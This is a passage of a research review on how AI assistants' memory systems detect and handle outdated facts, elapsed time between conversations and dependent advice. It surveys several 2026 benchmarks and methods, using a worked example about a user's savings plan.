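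TRACE, their own method, makes the decision later, when the assistant returns to the task. One pass lists events that might have undermined a stored fact, and a second checks each pairing. It improved on the best simpler method with every model they tried:

| Model | Best simpler method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.9% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.0% | 52.3% |

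On the 60 scenarios where Xiong and colleagues ran both, TRACE scored 58.9%, well below CUPMem. But TRACE used only about 500,000 tokens per scenario, compared with two million for CUPMem and about 216,000 for the simpler methods. Checking every update against large parts of the store takes many tokens, and a product with millions of users would have to pay for them whether or not anyone later asked about the facts concerned.

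CUPMem's headline score may also partly reflect how the test was run. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* reports a test of CUPMem on medical conversations, in which it processed the whole history because nobody had marked which sessions contained the conflicts. If those sessions were marked for it on STALE, part of its score came from having that information. Chao and colleagues themselves call CUPMem a targeted prototype, and it depends on a list of ten areas of life that they drew up in advance.

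### Overreacting to passing remarks

An assistant can also be too quick to change its record. Suppose a user who has loved spicy food for years says they can't face it this week because of a stomach bug. If the assistant stores "dislikes spicy food", its restaurant suggestions will be worse for months.

STALE can't detect when an assistant retires facts that are still true, because the old fact is out of date in all 400 scenarios. The grader passes an answer to a direct question if it recognises that the old fact may no longer be true. An assistant that doubted every stored fact would do very well on those questions, and probably on the requests that assume the old fact too. CUPMem's high scores there therefore don't show how often it makes this mistake.

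The test also doesn't cover what happens when a temporary change ends, because Chao and colleagues had a model estimate how long each new situation would last and set the questions within that period. The leg is always still broken when the user asks about the commute, so the test doesn't check whether the assistant suggests the bike again once the leg has healed. CUPMem has no label for a fact that is only suspended. StateGraph has a class for temporary exceptions, which lets it set a fact aside for a limited time or in limited circumstances without changing it in general. The instructions for updating memory in *DyadMem* (2026), a test of how assistants work with users over time, include a similar rule that a temporary restriction does not reverse a stable preference.

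Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, measure both kinds of mistake. In some of their 56 short histories, a reliable source reports a change and the system should accept it. In others the challenge is weak, such as a rumour or something the assistant itself made up, and the system should keep what it has. Plasticity (*P*) is the share of questions it gets right in the first group, and stability (*S*) is the share in the second. They combine the two as

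2*PS* / (*P* + *S*)

A system that accepts nearly every new claim might have a plasticity of 100% and a stability of 20%. Its plain average would be 60%, but its combined score is 33%, because the combined score is low when either measure is low.

Ding and Wu tested six memory systems, whose overall accuracy ranged from 41.5% for Mem0 to 88.4% for A-MEM, which had scored 5.1% on STALE. They used different questions than STALE did, and had Gemini 3 Flash write the answers instead of GPT-4o-mini. A single accuracy figure is evidently a poor measure of how a memory system handles change.

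Each rewrite of a stored fact can lose or distort a detail, and there is some direct evidence that updating sparingly works better. *AtomMem* (2026) compares two update rules on the same set of extracted facts. The first rewrote a stored fact whenever new information about the same item or event changed it or added to it, which led to 959 rewrites. The second changed a fact only when the new information logically conflicted with it, which led to 301 updates. The second rule did better on every measure, and on most measures the first did worse than making no updates at all.

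### Waiting for a second sign

MINDSET, the cautious system built by Dutta and colleagues, waits for a signal of change or a repetition before it replaces a value. It does this with fixed formulas and no language model. For attributes that can have only one value at a time, such as where someone lives, it scores the contradiction *p* between the new value and the stored one. The score is 0 if the two contain the same words and 1 if they have none in common. It then estimates how likely the difference is to be a real change over time:

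*T* = *p* × min(1, 0.35*c* + 0.20*l* + 0.40*z* + 0.25*r*)

Here *c* is how well the context matches, from 0 to 1, and *l* is 1 if the new statement is the later one. *z* is 1 if the new statement contains wording that signals a change. *r* is 0 if the user has never given the new value before, 0.5 if the system has set it aside once, and 1 if it has done so twice or more. Wording that signals a change counts twice as much as being newer.

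Suppose the store lists Delhi as a user's home, the context matches halfway, and the software recognises "moved" as a signal. "I've moved to Mumbai" then scores 0.775, while a first mention of Mumbai without such wording scores 0.375. A higher score increases the penalty for leaving the record unchanged. Under a separate rule for the clearest cases, the system files the new value as an exception and keeps the old one if *p* is at least 0.60 and the user has neither given a signal nor repeated the new value. This rule would also stop Dana's May bonus from replacing her normal pay if she mentioned it only once and in neutral words.

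The evidence that this caution improves answers is thin. MINDSET had only a narrow lead on LongMemEval. Dutta and colleagues also switched off parts of the system one at a time on LoCoMo, another test of long conversations. Removing the estimate of change over time lowered the answer score from 0.428 to 0.424, and so did removing the margin that makes the system less likely to switch. The effect may have been so small because LoCoMo mostly tests recall. MINDSET also has a more basic limit: it only compares values of the same attribute, so its formulas can't connect a broken leg to a bike commute.

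*EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model judge what has changed but doesn't let it overwrite anything in the record. After each session, the model reads the new conversation along with the most closely related part of the record, and writes down individual facts, each with a supporting quotation. If a new fact replaces an older one of the same kind, the model links them and the older one counts as superseded. If two facts contradict each other and it isn't clear which holds, the model links them as conflicting and both count as disputed.

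Each fact also gets a scope. Lasting traits are global, while other facts are limited to a domain, a task or a single situation. "Can't face spicy food this week" would apply to a single situation, so it shouldn't affect a recommendation three months later.

When the user asks a question, the system retrieves the ten facts most similar to it, along with everything linked to those facts. A small model trained by Xiang and colleagues then writes a few lines on how to use them. In their example, a user once enjoyed hiking, came to prefer the beach, and is now recovering from a knee injury. If the user asks about holidays, the assistant should treat the beach as the current preference and hiking as a past one. It should also avoid suggesting anything strenuous because of the injury, which doesn't change what the user likes.

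EvoMemState, using the small model Qwen3-8B, scored 57.6% on MemSyco-Bench, which tests whether assistants use remembered information appropriately. The best of nine other systems scored 45.4%. Removing the links between facts lowered EvoMemState's score to 48.7%, and removing the written guidance lowered it to 49.6%. When Xiang and colleagues added the guidance to Mem0, accuracy on changed preferences rose from 54.5% to 72.7%, but accuracy on personalised recommendations fell from 57.7% to 48.8%, perhaps because the guidance made the assistant too wary of preferences that were still valid.

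No rule will stop every wrong update, so the system needs to be able to undo them. *MoM* (2026) gives the example of a client's budget of $30,000, which a later message raises to $50,000. A week after that, the user says the $50,000 was a mistake. To restore the old value, the system must have kept it and its link to the new one. Current systems are poor at this. In *EvalMem* (2026), cases in which a change was rolled back were the hardest group, with 47.3% accuracy.

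Another option is to store a claim without yet treating it as true. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) describes a system that can accept new information, reject it or hold it as pending. A pending claim stays on record in case more evidence arrives, but it can't change an answer in the meantime.

### Dana's remark under the four labels

Dana's remark on 20 April establishes how many days she works, but it makes a pay cut only likely. Strictly speaking, it therefore doesn't meet the first condition for an implicit conflict. The reviewers of STALE rejected scenarios in which the new statement was too weak to invalidate the old fact, so the test has few if any cases like hers.

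MINDSET would miss the problem, since working days and pay are different attributes. EvoMemState could mark the two facts as conflicting, but only if its model read the part of the store containing the pay figure, and a chat about free Fridays might not cause that part to be retrieved. CUPMem has the best chance, because it searches for other areas that a change could affect, and pay is an obvious one to check when working hours change.

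Suppose that Dana had also mentioned in March that she worked five days a week and travelled to the office on Fridays. CUPMem's labels would then apply to her record as follows:

| Stored fact | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Works five days a week | Replace | She has given the new value, four |
| Travels to the office on Fridays | Stale | It has ended, and nothing takes its place |
| Pays 1,100 rent | Keep | Her rent doesn't depend on her hours |
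| Spends 1,300 on everything else | Keep | She may now spend more or less, but the remark is no evidence of either |
| Has a flat viewing on 12 June | Keep | The appointment doesn't depend on her hours |
| Takes home 3,000 a month | Unknown | Four days may mean less pay, or the same hours compressed |

Each of the other labels would be wrong for her pay. With "keep", the assistant would continue telling her to save 600 a month. With "replace", it would need a new figure, and the obvious one is 2,400, four fifths of 3,000. If her employer had only compressed her hours, the assistant would then tell her to give up a savings plan she could still afford. "Stale" would mean that the old figure no longer applied, and nobody knows whether that is true.

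The assistant still knows something about a figure labelled "unknown". If her rate of pay is the same, she takes home between 2,400 and 3,000, so she can save between nothing and 600 a month. The March advice is right only at the top of that range. To work this out on 1 July, the assistant needs the old figure as well as the label.

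## Accounting for time that passes between conversations

Dana writes nothing between 20 April and 1 July, so the memory system has no new statement to compare with her record, even though her situation may have changed. When asked, current models can nearly always work out how long a gap was, but they often go on to answer as though it hadn't happened.

### Why a model does not notice the gap

A model computes only while it processes an input and generates a reply. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls the rest of the time its standby state. When the next message arrives, the model can estimate the gap only from the text. Message length is poor evidence, because a user may think for an hour and type ten words, or paste in a long document in a second. Das points out in *TIME* (2026) that unless the text states the time, a model generally treats a reply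 after two weeks like one after two seconds.

The software around the model can supply the time by putting a timestamp on every message or stating today's date once. It can also offer a clock tool, which returns the current date when the model calls it. Or the software can calculate the elapsed time and insert a note, such as "the appointment was 30 days ago".

According to *Before You Continue* (2026), widely used chat products don't timestamp each message, and at most give the model the current date or time. The missing timestamps seem to matter a great deal. The paper tested 13 models on conversations in which a user was about to break a time limit mentioned earlier, or already had. In one, a patient due for sedation at 11:30 has to stop drinking two hours before, and at 10:05 asks whether to sip or gulp a bottle of water. With a timestamp on every message, the models caught 36.1% of such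 violations. With only the current time and the time of the earlier event, which is enough to work out the answer, they caught 18.6%.

The models caught only 30.5% of violations overall, but not because they couldn't do the arithmetic. When asked directly how much time had passed or remained, they answered correctly 92.4% of the time. Claude Opus 5 caught 84.9% of violations, far more than any other model, but it also gave the most false warnings, in 7% of the cases where the user was within the limit.

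### Users who return after an appointment

Su and colleagues, who described Mary and her medical check-up, studied gaps of a month or more between conversations. They wrote synthetic episodes in Chinese about 19 kinds of appointment, including visa interviews, driving tests and house viewings. The assistant had notes on the appointment, how to prepare for it, and the user's old plan to rest tonight and continue tomorrow. The user then came back and asked how to spend the evening. Only the date of return and how the model learned it varied. Five models produced 940 responses.

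The models correctly treated the appointment as upcoming the day before, but often still treated it as upcoming after the date had passed. In the basic version, the model had to call a clock tool to learn the date. The table compares this version with three kinds of extra help on matched cases.

| Extra help | Still treated as upcoming, clock tool only | Still treated as upcoming, with the help |
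|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's message | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| Clock result already in the input | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| Computed statement that the date has passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

In the remaining version, the user asked for advice as of a named date. When that date fell after the appointment, no model treated the appointment as upcoming.

Even after checking the clock, models still treated the event as upcoming in 42 of 92 answers. Four of the models show their reasoning, and in 116 of 346 cases they wrote there that the date had passed but did not take this into account in the answer. One model mentioned that Mary's check-up was a month ago, then told her to write down the details of the 6 May appointment and get an early night.

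Errors varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B produced 39 of the 42 errors, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made none in 21 answers. When the clock result was already in the input, errors rose from 18 of 93 after a 30-day gap to 30 of 93 after a 120-day gap. Su and colleagues suggest that models interpret words such as "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes relative to the day the user returns. If so, notes should store calendar dates instead.

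The computed statement removed this error but exposed another. In 54% of the answers that followed it, the model's wording suggested that the event had been completed, although nothing in the notes showed this. The share that actually assumed completion is probably lower, because Su and colleagues counted these answers by matching words, which also picks up careful phrasings such as "if you've had your check-up".

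A computed note helped much less in *Before You Continue*, where adding the current time and the time since the earlier event raised the share of violations caught from 33.6% to 41.6%. This may be because the model still had to connect a number of minutes or hours with a rule, whereas Su and colleagues' note gave it the conclusion, that the appointment date had passed. Software that has the appointment date on record can include that conclusion in the note.

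### Deciding when to check again

After a gap, an assistant also has to decide whether to rely on what it found earlier or look again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built a test of this called TicToc. Its 76 scenarios range from share prices that change within seconds to regulations that hardly change. In each of 1,864 conversations, the assistant has already used a tool to look something up or carry out a request, and the user then asks a related question. Each conversation has three versions, in which the user asks after a short, medium or long gap. At least five people judged whether the assistant should use the tool again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions with a clear preference.

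A model's score averages how often it checks when people would check and how often it answers directly when people would. A model that always checks therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing. The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored more than 65% with them. Timestamps made most models check more often in both kinds of case, so the models weren't distinguishing facts that go out of date from facts that don't.

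A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training small open models on the human judgments improved them substantially. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

Models also checked more often in longer conversations, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that they use the number of turns to estimate roughly how much time has passed. This would fail with Dana, whose conversations are short and months apart. TicToc also covers only information that a tool can fetch. No tool can find out how the viewing went, so the assistant would have to ask her, and she would soon tire of being asked about everything.

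### Acting at the right time

An assistant could also plan ahead, for instance by making a note on 2 March to ask about the viewing after 12 June. Psychologists call this prospective memory, which means remembering to do something when a certain time or event arrives, without being prompted at that moment.

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, test it with a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step the model chooses an everyday activity, such as making coffee or toast, and decides whether any of its pending tasks is due. There are 81 scored tasks. Some are due at a set time, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00, and others when something happens, such as an appointment slot opening. A few change or move to another time during the week. The model has to check the clock or the inbox to see what they show. Its score is

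F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* counts tasks done when due, *FP* actions that were not due, and *FN* due tasks that the model missed. Acting at every step therefore scores badly, and so does rarely acting.

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight setups. The best setup let the model switch on a periodic reminder to check for new information. This setup averaged 65.1% across the models, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with it. (The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as GPT-5.4's score, but its tables show that this is the average.) Automatic reminders every 30 minutes lowered the average to 57.8%, because the number of actions that were not due rose from 178 to 489. No setup scored above 50% on tasks carried over from an earlier day, or on tasks that had changed since the model first learned of them. Advice over several weeks involves many tasks of both kinds.

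A separate list of pending tasks helps. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each intention with its goal, any condition for acting on it, and links to the messages it came from. On PM-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52% to 76%, although the best rival memory method reached 73%. The system drops a one-off intention once it has acted on it, but the researchers acknowledge that acting doesn't prove the user's goal has been met. For Dana's viewing, the entry should stay open until she says what happened.

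*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which the user never asks for a reminder. In its example, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, the conversation moves on, and later the user writes that they have arrived. The assistant should mention the cello. The test has 1,265 tasks of this kind, some of them about deadlines. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 gave the reminder in 98% of the straightforward cases, but it stayed silent in only 44% of the cases where the problem had already gone away. GPT-4o gave the reminder less often in the straightforward cases (63%) but stayed silent more often when the problem had gone away (83%). The cases that call for silence don't include deadlines, so the test can't show how often models give needless warnings about time.

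The models still had the information. In conversations of 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o answered about 98% of direct questions about the earlier remark, but acted on it unprompted in fewer than 40% of cases. When the user explicitly asked for a heads-up at the start, GPT-4.1's score on deadlines rose from 58.7% to 81.1%. An assistant might get some of the same benefit by writing its own instruction when it stores a dated plan.

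### Review dates by kind of fact

When a fact has no expiry date, as with Dana's rent, the software needs a way to decide when to stop relying on it. One simple rule gives each kind of fact a half-life of *h* days. The chance that the fact still holds *t* days after the user last confirmed it is then

*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This chance is 50% after one half-life and 25% after two. If a cold has a half-life of 5 days, it is 5% likely to persist after 21 days. If an address has a half-life of 5 years, it is 97% likely to hold after 90 days. Turning the formula round gives a review date. If the assistant should check a fact once its chance of holding falls to *p*, the time to do so is

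*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

For *p* = 80%, this is about a third of the half-life, which is a day and a half for the cold and 19 months for the address. The next table applies the rule to Dana, using made-up half-lives.

| Fact | Last stated | Half-life | Chance it holds on 1 July | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1,100 rent | 2 March | 2 years | 89% | 23 October |
| Spends 1,300 on everything else | 2 March | 6 months | 63% | 30 April |
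| Works four days a week | 20 April | 2 years | 93% | 11 December |
| Takes home 3,000 a month | 2 March | 2 years | 89% | 23 October |

*Springdrift* (2026) describes a working system that uses the same formula to reduce its confidence in stored facts, with a default half-life of 30 days. In the examples above, that rate would leave confidence in the three-week-old cold too high, at 62% of its original level, and confidence in the 90-day-old address too low, at 12.5%. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) tested retrieval on Wikipedia articles and simulated patient records and found that using one rate for everything did 18 times worse than ignoring age.

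In *Fortunate Recall*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) therefore sort facts into eleven categories with different half-lives. When they replaced the categories with general rules, the share of correct results hardly changed, but the rate of made-up answers rose from 12.0% to 24.2%. The half-lives only help to rank memories for retrieval, so they can't serve as review dates. Financial facts have a half-life of 5 days, and if that described the probability that a fact is still true, Dana's rent figure would almost certainly be wrong within a month.

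Better half-lives could come from data. *HALO* (2025) estimates them from the intervals between a fact's past updates, and *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) trains a model to predict how long a fact will stay true from its wording. A single user will rarely have moved house often enough for the first method to work, so an assistant would have to start from how often other people typically move.

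### Limits of the half-life rule

The rule assumes that a fact is equally likely to stop being true tomorrow however long it has lasted. Karhade fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of survival is exp(−(*t*/*τ*)^*κ*). Here *τ* sets the timescale, and *κ* = 1 gives the half-life rule. In every group of Wikipedia facts and nine of the ten groups of patient facts, *κ* was below 1, meaning that the longer a value had lasted, the less likely it was to be replaced. The same is probably true of addresses, since people who have lived somewhere for ten years tend to stay. Colds, however, are more likely to end the longer they have lasted. Almost everyone who caught one yesterday still has it today, but the rule gives a chance of 87%.

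The average time that a kind of fact stays true can also be badly wrong for a particular person. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) notes that the same type of information can be long-lasting for one user and temporary for another. Dana was arranging to view a flat in March, so she is more likely than most tenants to have moved by July.

The rule also ignores anything the user has said since. It treats the information about Dana's pay and rent as equally reliable, even though her remark about Fridays casts doubt on the pay. The assistant should use the half-life only for a starting estimate, then adjust that estimate for new evidence. A single threshold of 80% is also too crude, because being wrong about a favourite takeaway matters much less than being wrong about a medicine.

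The rule doesn't suit events with a fixed date. Dana's appointment was upcoming until 12 June and then it was over, cancelled or moved, rather than becoming gradually less likely to be upcoming from March to June. Mullick and Tüzün give such facts more weight as the event's date approaches and let them expire afterwards.

### Dana's viewing on 1 July

When Dana returns, the date of her viewing has passed and its outcome is unknown, a state Su and colleagues call "passed-unresolved". The software can identify this state without a language model and insert a note such as "The viewing planned for 12 June was 19 days ago. Outcome unknown."

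With that note, the assistant should stop offering the checklist as preparation, but it shouldn't assume that Dana went. Rewriting the plan as "Dana viewed a flat on 12 June", the way ChatGPT automatically revises past trips, would record an event that may never have happened. The software should also keep the checklist, since she will need it again if the agent moved the viewing to July.

Whether Dana took the flat matters even if she asks only about her savings. If she did, she may already be paying a different rent, and the 89% in the table is too high. The assistant therefore has a reason to find out before it relies on a rent of 1,100, even though her rent isn't due for review until October.

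## Tracing which facts and advice a change affects

One change can make several stored facts wrong. If Dana has moved into the new flat, her rent has changed, and so has the amount she can save. When a memory system detects a change, it also has to find the dependent facts, meaning the facts and advice that held only while the old fact was true.

### Storing the reasons for each belief

In the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers developed a method called truth maintenance for tracing what a change affects. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that runs alongside a reasoning program and records why the reasoning program treats each statement as true. De Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) gives a short account of how such a system works.

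Every belief has one or more justifications. A justification lists the beliefs it needs, and it can also list beliefs that would defeat it. The belief that Dana takes home 3,000 might need her message of 2 March, and the belief that her pay may have changed would defeat it. A justification is valid if the system holds every belief it needs and none that would defeat it. When something changes, the system works through the consequences:

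1. It drops any belief that no longer has a valid justification.
2. It looks up every other belief that relied on the dropped one.
3. It keeps those that have another valid justification and drops the rest.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing else changes.
5. If a reason later becomes valid again, it restores the beliefs that rested on it.

Step 3 protects beliefs that have more than one reason behind them. Dana's rent and other spending come to 2,400 a month. If her salary is cut from 3,000 to 2,400, the belief that she can cover her spending survives because the new salary also supports it. The advice to save 600 does not survive because only the old salary supports it.

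The system also forbids circular support. Suppose an assistant believed that Dana could afford the plan because she was keeping to it, and that she was keeping to it because she could afford it. If each belief could justify the other, the assistant would keep both no matter how much Dana's pay was cut.

Dropping a belief is different from believing the opposite. After Dana's remark about Fridays, the 3,000 figure would have the same status as a fact that CUPMem labels "unknown".

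### Dana's savings plan under each possibility

If Dana takes home *P* a month, the amount she can save is

*P* − 1,100 − 1,300 = *P* − 2,400

If her pay fell in proportion to her days, she has 2,400 − 1,100 − 1,300 = 0 left and can't save the 600 as advised. If her employer only fit the same hours into fewer days, the advice still holds. With a smaller pay cut, she would have between 0 and 600 left.

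Until she says which of these is true, the assistant should suspend the plan, neither repeating the advice to save 600 nor telling her to stop saving.

Doyle's system can drop the 3,000, but it works with one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so it can't hold two possible budgets side by side. De Kleer designed his own system to do this. It labels each belief with the assumptions under which it holds. If *E* is a set of assumptions and *J* is the set of recorded justifications, a belief *n* holds under *E* when it follows from the two together:

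*E*, *J* ⊢ *n*

The label of *n* lists the smallest sets of assumptions for which this is true, leaving out any that contradict themselves. With two possible assumptions about Dana's pay, the labels come out like this:

| Belief | Holds if |
|---|---|
| She pays 1,100 in rent and spends 1,300 on everything else | Either is true |
| She takes home 3,000 | Her hours were compressed |
| She takes home 2,400 | Her pay fell in proportion |
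| She can save 600 a month | Her hours were compressed |
| She has nothing left to save | Her pay fell in proportion |
| She can cover her rent and other spending | Either is true |

The system also records that the two assumptions can't both be true, but keeps reasoning from each one separately. When Dana says what happened to her pay, the assistant discards one assumption and can read the answer off the labels without redoing any reasoning.

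This flexibility requires extra computation. With *n* assumptions, the system could face up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for twenty doubtful facts. The labels let it avoid listing them all, but de Kleer accepts that his design does extra work when the user needs only one solution. That extra work is trivial when only one pay figure is in doubt.

When a fact returns to its old value, some of the advice based on it may still be out of date. If Dana's pay fell in April and returned to 3,000 in August, she could save 600 a month again, but she would no longer reach 7,200 for the year because she saved nothing while her pay was lower. The monthly advice depends on her current pay and the yearly total on her pay in all twelve months, so a record that treated them as one piece of advice would restore the yearly total by mistake.

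In these older systems, the reasoning program supplies every justification in a fixed format, whereas an assistant's memory system has only a conversation as input.

### Why assistants miss the dependent facts

*MEME*, the test in which a single text file was best at recalling past values, also measured how well memory systems follow dependencies between facts. Its invented users state a rule, such as which medicine to switch to if their health condition changes to high blood pressure, and later report the change. The medicines have made-up names, so a model can't answer from its training.

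Suppose a fact *v* depends on another fact *u*, and *u* changes to *u*′. If the user has stated a rule *φ* that covers the change, the correct new value is

*v*′ = *φ*(*u*′)

If there is no such rule, as with Dana's pay on 1 July, the correct answer is "uncertain". The system gets credit only if it answers correctly both before and after the change. Otherwise, a system that had never stored the medicine could score points by answering "uncertain".

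*MEME* first appeared in May 2026, and the current version omits ten "uncertain" questions that had definite answers. Across the six memory systems and 100 conversation histories, average accuracy was 3% when the system had to derive a new value and 2% when the right answer was "uncertain". The single text file did best, with 5% and 6%. GPT-4.1 mini scored only 3% on each, even when given the whole history instead of a memory system.

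The researchers followed one case through all six systems. In four of them, the message reporting the change never reached the answering model. A question about a medicine is worded similarly to the stored medicine and the rule about it, but may have no wording in common with a remark about blood pressure. In the other two, Mem0 and search by meaning, the model received the change but still gave the old value.

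Retrieving more text therefore solves only part of the problem. *MEME* raised the number of retrieved entries from 5 to 40 in three systems, using 40 of the histories. Accuracy on derived values never exceeded 2%. On "uncertain" questions, the accuracy of the two searches over raw text peaked at 22% and 24% with 20 entries, then fell. With 20 or more entries, both the rule and the change were in the input for 45% of failures on derived values and 84% of failures on "uncertain" questions.

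A stronger answering model didn't help much either. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Sonnet 4 left derived values at about 2% and raised "uncertain" answers from 0% to 12% for the two raw-text searches. Sonnet 4 could not reason from a change that retrieval had left out, and it often failed to connect a retrieved change to the question.

Telling the model how to reason helped more. One prompt told it to identify the rule, then check whether the underlying fact had changed before answering. With search by meaning, the prompt raised accuracy to 34% on derived values and 42% on "uncertain" questions. It hardly helped the systems that hadn't retrieved the change. When the prompt was used on every question, it also cut search by meaning's accuracy at repeating unchanged facts from 95% to 55%.

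The largest gain came from giving a stronger model control of the memory. On 20 histories, Claude Opus 4.7 edited the single text file and reached 32% on derived values and 60% on "uncertain" questions. When it stored a fact, it also wrote down what the fact depended on. When a change arrived, it searched the file for notes that mentioned the changed fact and rewrote the facts that depended on it. The file then contained a plain statement of the new value, which retrieval could find and the answering model could copy.

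For Dana, such a note might read "save 600 a month, as long as take-home pay is 3,000". The format matters, because the same model scored 4% or less with Mem0 and Graphiti, which both break text into short facts and dropped the words "as long as" in doing so.

This approach cost $1.52 per history, about 23 times as much as using GPT-4.1 mini. It also damaged other parts of the memory, lowering accuracy from 95% to 60% at repeating unchanged facts and from 70% to 20% at listing past values. Part of the remaining gap came from the answering model, Claude Sonnet 4, which reached just 60% and 80% when given only the relevant facts.

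### Where the links come from

Dana's savings plan depends on her pay, and the assistant knows this because it did the subtraction. Her pay depends on her hours, but neither she nor the assistant has said so. Four research projects from 2026 identify links like these in different ways.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (*PACMI*, 2026) describe a direct descendant of truth maintenance in which people mark the links in advance. In Tether, a system from *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes down the links when it records a conclusion. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HoldMem, a test memory that links each stored value to its sources. TRACE (Xiong and colleagues) stores no links for implicit changes and has a model look for them when the assistant returns to a task.

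| Method | Source of the links | What the researchers tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACMI | Human annotation | 300 questions, each after one change | 99% correct, against 90% for the best alternative |
| Tether | A model, when it records a conclusion | 2,903 decisions about whether to publish an item | Published 0.3% of items whose premises had failed, against 62% without links |
| HoldMem | The sources a value draws on, or the records the model cited | 48 stored values per invented person, after records or definitions changed | Open models corrected at most 25% of the changed values that needed calculation |
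| TRACE | A model, when the assistant returns | Implicit conflicts between attributes in STALE | 18 to 28 percentage points above the best simpler method |

PACMI gives each memory one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. In its example, a memory about a hotel supports a claim, and a booking decision uses that claim. When the hotel sells out, PACMI marks the memory as superseded, the claim as needing verification, and the decision as historical only. Old entries keep their original text, so the assistant can still answer questions about the past.

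These fixed steps can wrongly discard advice like Dana's. If her pay rose to 3,100, they would mark the old figure as superseded and could mark the plan to save 600 as historical only, even though she could still afford it. The software would have to redo the subtraction to check that.

The 99% accuracy is also weak evidence that tracing links improves answers. When Wang and colleagues turned the tracing off, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which was not a statistically significant increase. Turning off a separate check, for questions that assume an outdated fact, lowered accuracy much more, to 83%. Each case had only six old memories and the assistant could retrieve five entries, so the answering model usually received the new information even without tracing. All 100 cases had the same chain of two links, and PACMI was given those links while most of the systems it was compared with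 were not.

The test of Tether was harder, with long histories in which the change and its consequences were far apart. In one history, an assistant checks a software library, which passes because it relies on a model signed with a valid security key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user shares a notice that the key has been revoked, but the notice doesn't mention the library. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish the library, and the memory still lists it as having passed.

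With Tether, the model that records a result such as "the library passed" also lists in a field what that result depends on. Before the assistant reads the memory, ordinary software follows these links through the whole store. If anything the result depends on has failed, the software shows the result as unsettled, and the assistant runs the check again. This took 37% fewer checks than verifying everything each time.

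Recording links at that moment is easier because the reasons are in view. The model recorded 99.8% of the links when the user stated the relation in the same message as the request to verify, 84% when the relation came up in an earlier session, and 66% when it came up in a later one. As more links were missing, the assistant published a larger share of failing items, reaching 9.4% in the earlier-session case and 22.1% in the later-session case. It published 40 of the 81 failing items that had a missing link, but only 1 of the 370 that had a complete chain of links.

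Passing remarks also caused errors. Wang and colleagues replayed 24 real security notices for software written in Go. When the user forwarded a notice and asked for a new check, Tether stopped every item that depended on the faulty one. When the user only mentioned the notice in passing and gave a range of versions, the assistant went on to publish two thirds of the faulty items themselves. Dana's comment about her Fridays is also a passing remark, and it contains even less information.

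None of this shows that a model can find links in ordinary conversation. PACMI's annotators supplied the links, and the conversations in the Tether and *MEME* tests state them. TRACE has to infer them, but with two of the three models it missed almost half of the cases. The inference did help, since accuracy with Qwen3.5-122B fell from 52.3% to 26.5% without it.

### Working out the new value

Finding an outdated fact doesn't guarantee that the assistant will replace it correctly. Xu and colleagues measure the two steps separately. Let *m* be the share of changed values that the memory fails to notice, *r* the share of noticed ones that it then answers correctly, and *a* the share of unnoticed ones that it answers correctly anyway. Its accuracy on changed values is

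(1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*

The distinction is useful because two versions of HoldMem scored almost the same for different reasons. In both, a user had changed the definition of terms such as "important contacts", which might mean anyone they had met a certain number of times in recent weeks. One version detected none of the changes, so *m* was 1 and its accuracy was *a*, 7.5%. The other detected nearly all of them, so its accuracy was close to *r*, which was 6.7%. The first version therefore needs better detection, while the second needs to calculate better.

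Calculation was the main weakness of the four open models in the study. When a changed value had to be worked out from several records, they got it right at most 25% of the time. Ordinary software that calculated the values exactly got at least 91% right. Qwen3.5-9B closed most of the gap when it wrote a small program for the software to run. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 91.8% without a program when it could see all the records, but it read up to 44,357 tokens for each value.

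Dana's plan needs only a subtraction, which a current model should be able to do. Since the advice record includes the calculation, ordinary software could also redo it whenever a figure changes.

HoldMem also exposed a gap in linking advice to its premises. When it linked a value only to the records that the model had cited, it missed 16.9% of changes after records were revised and 32.4% after definitions changed. Most of the misses involved records that became relevant later, or old ones that dropped out of a time window. Suppose Dana mentions in May that she has started paying 200 a month for a car. This contradicts none of her individual March figures, and the advice record has no link to a car that she didn't own at the time, but the savings plan still fails. The plan needs a link to her total spending, so that any new regular cost triggers a recalculation.

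Linking to whole sources has the opposite problem of causing unnecessary rechecks. When HoldMem rechecked a value after any new activity in the sources it used, such as email or the calendar, it missed almost no changes but also rechecked more than 99% of the values that hadn't changed.

### Tracing at write time or answer time

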